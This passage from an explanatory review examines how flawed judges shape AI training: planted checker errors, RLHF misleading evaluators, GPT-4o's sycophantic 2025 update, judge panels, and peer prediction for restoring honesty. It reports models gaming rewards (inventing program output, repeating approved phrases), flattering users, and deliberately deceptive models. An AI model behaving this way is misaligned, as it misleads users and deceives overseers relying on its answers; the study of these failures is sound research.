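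They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. But their paper does not mention this and describes the training as standard practice.

The human measurements still matter, because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF even though they could consult the passage. If half of the answers are right, J is one minus twice the error rate, so with the general reward model the evaluators' J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, which means their verdicts had become almost uninformative about which answers were right. But the training gave the policy little chance to become more accurate, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is plausible, but think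 the reported effects are probably much too large.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Wen and colleagues couldn't control which mistakes their judges made. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a program as the judge and chose its mistakes. The program marked answers to sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the true answers were always available. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with one of these mistakes at a time, then tested them on 500 new sums.

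| Planted error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
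| Accepts any answer with a certain word related to code | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. In a *delay*, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached without errors. OLMo's 80.0% is well short of that level, so calling that run a delay understates the effect of the errors.

In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but levels off too early. When the judge accepted near misses, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, had little to learn from.

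In a *collapse*, accuracy falls. To use the code-related word, the models wrote a short program and made up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The polite opening reduced accuracy less because a model could add it to a correct calculation.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a feature t:

C(t) = average of (r* − m) / s over the answers that contain t

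Here r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. m and s are the mean and standard deviation of r* over the model's answers to the same question. C(t) is positive if answers with the feature are right more often than the model's other answers.

They then trained models with judges that accepted any answer containing a particular short phrase, and tried about 60 phrases. Common phrases with a negative C tended to cause a collapse, while common phrases with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative C usually disappeared during training, because the model gained more from getting the sums right. One phrase with a C of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and the model trained with it ended at 2% accuracy. Another phrase, with a C of −0.14, appeared in 5.9% of answers before training, and the model trained with it reached 89% accuracy.

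The judge's error rate before training poorly predicted the result. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the judge accept near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but did more damage than accepting near misses on both sides, probably because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives did less harm than false positives because the models could learn to avoid them. When the judge rejected every answer in English, it initially rejected almost all correct answers, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic.

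Occasional correct marking also helped. With a correct judge at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a correct judge at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct calculations.

### An error that works half the time

The planted errors in the table work every time the feature appears, except for the two random ones. Egashira and colleagues also tried errors that worked only some of the time. When the code-related word won approval 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. When the word won approval half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with correct marking.

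Egashira and colleagues do not explain this. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but C(t) depends only on whether answers are actually correct, so it is the same whether the error works every time or half the time.

Comparing the average rewards gives a simpler explanation. Let f be the chance that the feature wins approval for a wrong answer, b the accuracy of answers with the feature, and a the accuracy of answers without it. The average rewards are then

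- with the feature: b + (1 − b) f
- without the feature: a

If answers with the feature are almost always wrong, b is close to zero and the feature increases the model's reward only while f is greater than a. When f is 1, it always does. When f is 0.8, it does so until the model's ordinary answers are more than 80% accurate, a level Qwen can reach. When f is 0.5, it stops increasing reward much earlier, probably before the habit has spread. This explanation fits all three results, though Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

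If the explanation is right, the same error is more dangerous on harder questions. A trick that wins approval half the time still raises the model's reward when the model would otherwise be right only 30% of the time.

### Fifty-eight studies of automatic checkers

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey concludes that an error's structure matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. In one surveyed study, weak programming tests inflated the reward during training but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapses, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low.

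Errors that nobody planted can have the same effect. In one experiment in the survey, an AI judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of such a phrase. With a different judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. However, policies don't always exploit a judge's weaknesses. When researchers planted eight biases in AI judges, policies exploited only six, after 68 to 478 training steps.

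For a judge's error to do harm, the policy also has to be able to produce the feature that the judge wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues trained a chat-tuned Qwen model with the judge that accepted the code-related word, but the model never wrote the word, so the error did no harm.

The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from only one training run or one pairing of policy and judge. The survey mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, so it offers little direct evidence about human judges.

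### From automatic checkers to people

Training that reinforces approved answers also reinforces wrong answers that the judge approves, whether the judge is a program or a person. The strength of this effect is much less certain with human judges. Few people would approve an empty answer, and a person may grow suspicious when every answer starts the same way. People are also inconsistent, so a style that fools one rater may not fool the next. This should make human errors harder to exploit, as was the planted error that worked half the time.

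A reward model may remove this protection. Suppose raters prefer a confident answer to an equally good hesitant one 60% of the time. The reward model's formula turns this preference into a difference in score of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The policy can then earn an extra 0.41 with every confident answer, even though confidence sways a rater only some of the time.

How much this harms accuracy depends on how well the raters recognise right answers. If they prefer a right answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, being right is worth 2.2 points and easily outweighs sounding confident. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, being right is worth 0.20 points, about half as much as sounding confident. Exploitable errors should therefore do the most harm on the questions raters find hardest. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly, but real reward models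 learn them imperfectly.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by agreeing with people. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, including that their mistaken beliefs are correct. Unlike a model that has learned a common misconception, a sycophantic model changes its answer to suit the person asking.

Suppose 100 users ask whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and 60 of them believe it. Each user reveals their opinion in the question and approves only an answer that agrees with that opinion. A truthful model gets 40 approvals, and a model that gives the most common human answer gets 60. A sycophantic model acts as a human simulator for each user in turn, so it gets all 100 approvals, but 60 of its answers are wrong.

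This risk is probably greater when users judge the answers, because hired raters usually have less interest in hearing that someone else's belief is right. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence that training on hired raters' judgements made models misleading, but say that training on user feedback has already done so in deployed products.

The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

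The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to worsen the problem in some cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

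Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so it was a poor way to detect that the model had learned to please people. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

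The case shows that a reward based on approval can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It is unclear how much the user ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish measurements of their separate effects. OpenAI also didn't report whether the model's factual accuracy fell. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and hold back a model if its behaviour raises concerns, even if users in a trial like the model.

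## Learning from several judges who disagree

Developers often ask several people the same question and train on the answer that most of them give. In the example of the 1,000 claims, each rater gets an ordinary claim wrong 20% of the time. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three of them are. If they judge independently, the chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

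The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five wrong verdicts. On the 100 claims that touch a misconception, each rater is wrong 90% of the time, so by the same calculation the majority is wrong 99.1% of the time.

| Raters per claim | Majority wrong on an ordinary claim | Majority wrong on a misconception | Right answers expected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 730 |
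| 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% | 809 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% | 849 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 99.9% | 882 |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 900 |

The second column illustrates a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter picks one of two options, that all voters are equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, and that they vote independently (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the panel and approaches certainty. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that equal competence isn't essential. But if voters are more often wrong than right, the same mathematics makes a large panel almost certain to be wrong, as in the third column.

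Spreading verdicts over more claims can work better than having a panel judge each claim, because a model trained on one verdict per claim can average out random errors across similar claims. Suppose a panel of five cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. By Angluin and Laird's formula, this reduces the number of claims a learner needs by a factor of 2.2, but with five verdicts per claim, the total number of verdicts is 2.3 times as high. Panels make more sense when claims are scarce, or when the labels will serve as an answer key.

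### Close votes and unanimous votes

The margin of a vote gives some idea of how far to trust it. If independent judges are each right with probability p, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, then

odds that the majority is right = ( p / (1 − p) )^margin

Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 judges who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 2 to 0 vote would be right just as often as an 8 to 6 vote, because the accuracy depends only on the margin.

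Disagreement is also normal among accurate judges. With 20 independent judges who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost never wrong, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two judges will dissent about 61% of the time.

The formula fails when some questions mislead everyone. Five raters judging all 1,000 claims would produce these results:

| Vote | Claims expected | Majority wrong | Majority wrong if every claim were ordinary |
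|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 354 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 4 to 1 | 407 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 239 | 22% | 20% |

A unanimous verdict is less reliable here than one with a single dissenter, because the unanimous group contains 59 of the 100 misconceptions.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Raters who never speak to each other can still make correlated errors, because the same questions mislead them. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If k verdicts have an average pairwise correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel therefore carries as much information as a smaller independent one, of size

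effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1)ρ )

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two independent votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because any number of judges with this correlation is worth at most 1/ρ, or about 2.3 independent votes.

In the example of the 1,000 claims, raters judge each claim independently, but their errors have a correlation of 0.22 across the whole list because they all do badly on the same 100 claims. Five raters are therefore equivalent to 2.6 votes with uncorrelated errors, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 4.5.

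In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine AI judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a fixed label for the better answer. The panel's majority was right on 92.7% of 1,000 pairs, compared with a predicted 99.5% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. The best single judge scored 95.5%, but a developer would need gold labels to know which judge that was.

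Kohli also tested the judges on three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other. The panels were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set, MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46. Using judges from different companies helped little, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from two companies.

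Panels of people did better on these questions, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per question from a pool of 100 human answers, and used the majority of the same 100 as the answer key. A mistake that most people share would count as correct, so the comparison can't show how strongly human misconceptions are correlated.

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judge configurations to check product data for online shops. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, making the panel worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Judges from the same model family correlated much more strongly (0.53) than judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

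### Estimating each judge's accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each rater is and weights the votes accordingly, without using any true answers. Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Imperfect Annotations*, describe a modern version of the procedure:

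1. Guess the true answers by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge ten claims:

| Claims | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | true | true | false | true | true | true |
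| 4–6 | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| 7–9 | false | false | false | false | true | false |
| 10 | true | true | false | false | false | false |

A and B each disagree with the majority once, so their estimated error rate is 10%. C, D and E each disagree three times, which gives 30%. The full method estimates separate error rates for true and false claims, but one rate per rater is enough to show how it works.

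For claim 10, A and B each multiply the odds in favour of "true" by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. C, D and E each divide them by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Starting from even odds, the result is

9 × 9 / 2.33³ ≈ 6.4 to 1

The method now gives "true" a probability of 86%, even though the majority disagrees. The other nine answers stay the same. In the next round, the estimated error rate falls to 2% for A and B and rises to 39% for the others, and the probability that claim 10 is true reaches 99.9%. Ten claims are far too few to justify that much confidence, but with thousands of claims the estimated error rates become much more reliable.

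The method can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate raters agree with each other more often. If two raters make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, whatever the claim, then

2 × (share of claims on which they agree) − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their three error rates. Suppose A agrees with B on 66% of claims and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16, so (1 − 2e_A)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. A's error rate is therefore 10% if 1 − 2e_A is 0.8, or 90% if it is −0.8.

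Agreement between raters can't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Platanios and colleagues note that the data would be equally likely if every true answer were reversed and every rater's accuracy were swapped with their error rate. Starting from the majority vote builds in the assumption that most raters are right most of the time.

The method also assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed, and its estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose A's true error rate is 10% and B's and C's are 30%, but B and C learned from the same textbook and agree on 90% of claims. The equations then put A's error rate at 32% and B's and C's at 5%, because they treat the shared errors of B and C as skill and A's correct answers as errors.

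The same problem affects an expert on a panel where most members share a misconception. If someone who is always right joins a large panel judging the 1,000 claims, they will disagree with the consensus on the 100 misconceptions. They will therefore appear to be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 19% for an ordinary rater. Their vote will then count about one and a half times as much as anyone else's, which isn't enough to overrule the panel on those 100 claims.

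Kohli's AI judges had strongly correlated errors. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another dataset (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting judges by their accuracy on gold labels also barely helped. Gupta and Joshi report that a method that estimates the correlations directly helped in one study, but that correlation-based weighting brought little improvement in Kohli's. They also report that neither study tried these methods in reinforcement learning.

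Platanios and colleagues improve the method differently, by letting a rater's error rate depend on the question. One neural network predicts the true answer from the question itself, while others estimate how hard the question is and how competent each rater is on questions like it. The method can therefore identify a doctor who is reliable on drugs but not on X-rays. Training alternates between guessing the true answers and updating the networks. On five crowdsourced datasets, this improved accuracy by up to 25% over earlier ways of combining labels. The method still needs most raters to be right on most questions, because it starts from the same majority vote.

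### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume each question has one true answer, but some questions are ambiguous. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. Two people who disagree about which one can talk may both have read the sentence reasonably.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, found many such cases when they paid crowd workers to say what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. The workers all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". Another sentence said that when antibiotics were scarce, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about whether it expressed "treats", "prevents" or no clear relation between antibiotics and typhus. There may be no true answer to whether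 this sentence says that antibiotics treat typhus, even though there is one to whether they do.

Aroyo and Welty therefore keep the whole spread of answers. For one sentence, all 13 choices were "symptom". For another, workers chose "causes" five times, "side effect" four times and three other relations a total of six times. A majority label would make the second sentence, a doubtful training example, look as certain as the first. In their experiments, the spread became stable at about 15 workers per sentence.

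They also argue against using detailed instructions to force annotators to agree. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat locations as fixed, so a sentence about a woman who had come somewhere to get away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. The rule made annotators more consistent but did not improve the labels.

Using medical experts did not solve the problem either. They agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and their overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 81% for the crowd. One sentence mentioned a doctor who had identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Experts labelled the relationship as causal because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while the crowd read the sentence more literally.

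Aroyo and Welty conclude that, outside mathematics, truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence supports this for the meaning of sentences, where readers' interpretations are part of what is being measured, but not for facts about the world, where a popular belief can be false.

Most training treats disagreement as noise around a single answer, while *label distribution learning* tries to predict the spread of judges' labels. Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, consider both assumptions extreme and never entirely true. Predicting the spread can be useful even when the goal is a single answer, since several studies found that predicting the spread and then taking the most common label was more accurate than predicting that label directly.

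Reliably measuring how people's answers are spread takes many raters. If the whole population would split 60 to 40, an estimate from a panel of five is typically off by 22 percentage points, and an estimate from a panel of 100 by 5 points. Weerasoriya and colleagues note that three to ten annotators may be enough to find the most common label but are far too few to measure the spread. Their method pools annotators and questions that show similar patterns.

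The spread of votes can also contain information about the truth that a majority vote discards. If 100 raters judged each of the 1,000 claims, ordinary claims would split about 80 to 20 and misconceptions about 90 to 10. A developer who checked a few claims with each kind of split against an outside source would find that the more lopsided votes are usually wrong, and could reverse them. Real misconceptions won't show such a clear pattern, but a developer who keeps only the majority labels can't look for one.

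Ambiguity is hard to tell from error using verdicts alone. Repeated judgements expose slips, but people will defend a misconception as readily as a reasonable alternative reading. Rewording the question to specify one reading is often a better test. If the raters then agree, the original wording probably caused the disagreement.

### Rewarding judges for predicting each other

Another approach uses people's predictions of what others will say as evidence of who knows the correct answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. In a talk about this work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it rotate before it returns to its starting point? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii. The correct answer is 4, because going round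 the larger circle adds one more turn. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, that makes use of this difference. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

log( its actual share / its average predicted share )

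The average prediction is a geometric mean, and people get a separate score for predicting accurately. Suppose 70 people say 3 and 30 say 4. Those who say 3 expect 95% of people to agree with them, while those who say 4 expect only 30%. With natural logarithms, the answer 4 scores 1.25 and the answer 3 scores −0.21, because 4 is more common than people predicted.

The predictions add information to the votes, so this method can sometimes find the truth when the majority is wrong. But it can also favour a false belief whose supporters know they are unusual. If 2% of people think the Earth is flat and everyone else expects the figure to be 1%, "flat" is more common than predicted and gets the higher score.

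*Peer prediction* doesn't ask participants for predictions. It pays each one according to how much their answer helps a third party, the scorer, to predict someone else's answer:

score = log P( other's answer | my answer ) − log P( other's answer )

Suppose I am one of two raters who are each independently right about an ordinary claim 80% of the time, and half of all such claims are true. We agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Before seeing my answer, the scorer gives each possible answer from the other rater a 50% chance. After seeing mine, it gives a matching answer a 68% chance. My score is ln(0.68 / 0.50) = 0.31 if the other rater agrees with me and ln(0.32 / 0.50) = −0.45 if not.

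An honest rater averages 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about +0.07. A rater who answers by coin toss averages −0.07, and one who always gives the opposite of what they believe averages −0.21. Honesty therefore gives the highest average, even though nobody has checked whether the claim is true.

### A theorem about honesty

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem extends an earlier result to any number of participants and scorers. It assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities for each combination of answers the participants might give. Under this assumption, if everyone else is honest, no participant can raise their expected score by answering dishonestly. Other arrangements may also be stable, such as everyone giving the same empty answer, but none gives anyone a higher expected score than honesty does.

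The proof uses the fact that an honest participant's average score equals the information their answer gives about the others' answers, and that changing or blurring the answer can't add to that information. A logarithmic scoring rule also gives the scorer a reason to be honest, because it rewards accurate probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since people have different experiences and models have different training data. Their second theorem lets the priors differ, provided that participants and scorers come from the same population and their beliefs differ only by a bounded amount. With enough participants and scorers, honesty is approximately the best strategy with high probability. A lie designed to fit one scorer's beliefs gains little when many scorers with different beliefs share the decision.

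### A small model scoring a larger one

Qiu and colleagues tested whether this could repair a dishonest model. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The scorer was SmolLM-135M, a much smaller model with no special training. The researchers showed it a few earlier questions with two participants' answers, then a new question with one participant's answer. They measured how much that answer raised the probability SmolLM-135M gave to the other participant's answer.

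The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The researchers trained the deceptive copy on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer, to prefer the high-scoring one. This recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on marks from an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

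The experiment shows that the method can restore honesty, but not that it can teach a model new facts. The original Llama could already answer the questions correctly, and peer-prediction training had little effect on models that hadn't first learned to deceive. Truthful answers were also in the majority, because three of the four participants were honest.

In another comparison, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores matched the correctness of individual answers:

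| Size of scorer or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The figures are correlations, which tend to be low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong. Peer prediction did better with small scorers, while AI judges did better when they were large. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak scorer can't answer the question alone, so it depends more on the participant's answer, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. A method that works with weak scorers would be useful if no judge were as capable as the model under test. But with the largest scorer, peer prediction gave slightly higher scores to wrong answers, so a developer would need some gold labels to choose a suitable scorer.

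The results also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and four participants, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller scorer still gave honest answers higher scores when two participants were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. The researchers also tested the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF to answer reading questions, and small scorers were again better than larger ones at detecting its deceptive answers. This makes it less likely that the method detects only lies that a model was told to produce.

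### Shared mistakes also predict each other

Peer prediction rewards answers that carry information about other answers, and a common mistake carries plenty. Suppose half of each group in the list of 1,000 claims is true, and the scorer knows how often each participant agrees with an ordinary rater but can't recognise misconceptions. The two models compared earlier would then earn these average scores:

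| Participant | Agreement with an ordinary rater | Average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 73% | 0.11 | 100% |
| Gives the usual human answer | 81% | 0.21 | 90% |

The less truthful participant earns nearly twice as much. A scorer that could recognise misconceptions would only make their earnings equal, because it could predict a mistaken "yes" from a truthful "no". Answers that predict each other may all be false, as may labels that a model has made consistent with one another.

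Qiu and colleagues argue that an informed participant can do better by helping the scorer predict less informed ones. This is plausible for long answers. Someone who writes that the circle turns four times, although most people say three, gives the scorer information about both answers. However, the remark about what most people say is the part that helps predict less informed participants, and someone who believes the wrong answer could make the same remark.

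The theorem doesn't rule this problem out, because it concerns honesty and not truth. A participant who sincerely believes a misconception reports it honestly and is wrong. The theorem also compares an honest answer only with answers derived from it, such as its opposite, but a model may know both the truth and what people believe. In the example, a truthful participant who recognises a misconception averages −0.52 on that claim by telling the truth and +0.28 by giving the popular answer. This creates an incentive to act as a human simulator on those claims.

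Qiu and colleagues' results across subjects fit this concern. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that participants' prior beliefs differ less in science and mathematics. Common misconceptions could also explain the negative correlation in general knowledge, though the experiment didn't test this.

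Facts that only one participant knows are another difficulty. If nobody else's answer depends on such a fact, revealing it doesn't help the scorer predict those answers, so it earns no reward. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows something. This is also meant to make collusion harder. In the talk, they say they are not satisfied with it for either purpose and regard it as a heuristic.

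## Making human verdicts more accurate

Combining verdicts removes individual judges' slips but leaves the mistakes that most judges share. To correct those, a developer has to change what each judge sees or does before giving a verdict. Judges can have more time, see more evidence, check an answer one step at a time, or consider AI systems' criticisms of it. These changes remove different errors, and some also give a model new ways to mislead judges.

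### Time and evidence

More time can help a lot when judges have a text to read. QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages, has a hard subset that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the passage. Readers with no time limit got 89% of it right, according to figures cited in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The dataset's creators chose these questions because hurried readers got them wrong, which accounts for part of the gap.

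The benefit of taking more time is less clear when judges have nothing to look up. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.20 between how long people took and how accurate their judgements were, and that correlation may be partly because careful people take longer.

*Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not* (2024) gives a mathematical account of what slowness can achieve. Each person starts with a leaning, gathers evidence bit by bit, and decides when their belief reaches a threshold in either direction. Someone who starts close to the wrong threshold may cross it almost at once, so the fastest decisions mostly reflect the starting bias. In a large group, the slowest people choose the right answer with probability

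1 / ( 1 + e^(−θμ/D) )

Here θ is the threshold, μ is how strongly the evidence favours the right answer, and D is the noise in the evidence. The starting bias has dropped out of the formula. But if the evidence a person can recall favours the wrong answer, μ is negative, and the slowest deciders are wrong more often than right. Thinking for longer can therefore remove slips and hasty prejudices, but someone who spends an hour thinking about a common misconception, using only what they have heard, may just become surer of it.

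Better evidence can correct such a belief. One way to supply it is to have the model cite sources, so that the judge only needs to read the relevant passage. This catches invented quotations and fills gaps in the judge's knowledge, but it doesn't help when the sources are wrong. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn tried to fool a series of increasingly strict checking procedures. The strictest required several reputable sources, plus one that the judge had found independently. It still let through the claim that scientists had conclusively shown the existence of precognition, the supposed ability to foresee events, because an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics could all be read as supporting it. Dunn tested only a few examples, which he wrote himself, so they show that the procedure can fail but not how often.

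Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that checking citations cannot fully verify the long research reports that AI systems now write. A cited text may support a claim but be outdated or disputed, and some claims have no citation.

### Checking one step at a time

A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check each step. Splitting an answer into steps removes errors caused by overload, but the small errors in checking each step add up.

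Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a judge rejects 5% of right steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones, independently each time. The judge accepts the whole argument only if every step passes. Then

- chance of accepting a sound argument = 0.95¹⁰ = 60%
- chance of accepting an argument with one false step = 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 3%

The false-positive rate is very low, but the judge now rejects 40% of sound arguments. That may be a good tradeoff when a policy is searching for wrong answers that the judge will accept, since false positives are the errors it can exploit.

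Splitting can also remove context that a judge needs. Huang and colleagues tested automatic fact-checkers on claims from research reports. SAFE and FactCheck-GPT, which split text into small facts and compare them with search results, were right on 55.9% and 55.0% of claims. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, judged each sentence in the context of the whole report and was right on 83.4%. DeepFact-Eval also searched more thoroughly, so splitting explains at most part of the difference. Huang and colleagues point out that the evidence for such claims is often spread across a document.

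### Critiques from an AI system

A judge may also miss a mistake because nobody has pointed it out. A model can write a critique that names a suspected error and gives evidence, and the judge can then decide whether the criticism is right.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level experts in fields such as public health and control theory to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own specialities. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by inserting an error, such as reversed cause and effect, into a real sentence, so they knew the claim was wrong without having to settle the whole topic. The experts knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on them. Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden tests right.

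The researchers then used a procedure that they call *audit-then-score*:

1. An AI system checks the same claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the recorded label, it submits its own verdict and the evidence for it.
3. An expert compares the two explanations and changes the label if the AI system has the stronger case.
4. The researchers score the AI system against the revised labels.

Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9% over three rounds, each with a stronger AI system. The experts were much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unaided. They spent about 50% more time on the claims, which may explain part of the gain. Some of the improvement may also come from experts growing more suspicious, since 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false and a checker who rejected everything would have scored 84%.

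The audit could import the AI system's mistakes, and it did import a few. This breakdown of the hidden claims has totals that match the first round:

| Expert's own verdict | AI system's verdict | Share of hidden claims | Labels right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45% | All |
| Wrong | Right | 28% | 80% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 83% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | None |

The experts changed a correct label to a wrong one on four of the hidden claims (2.8%). The last row shows a bigger weakness, which is that when the expert and the AI system make the same mistake, there is no dispute and nobody looks at the claim again. A stronger AI system in a later round may find the mistake, but it will not if it has the same misconception.

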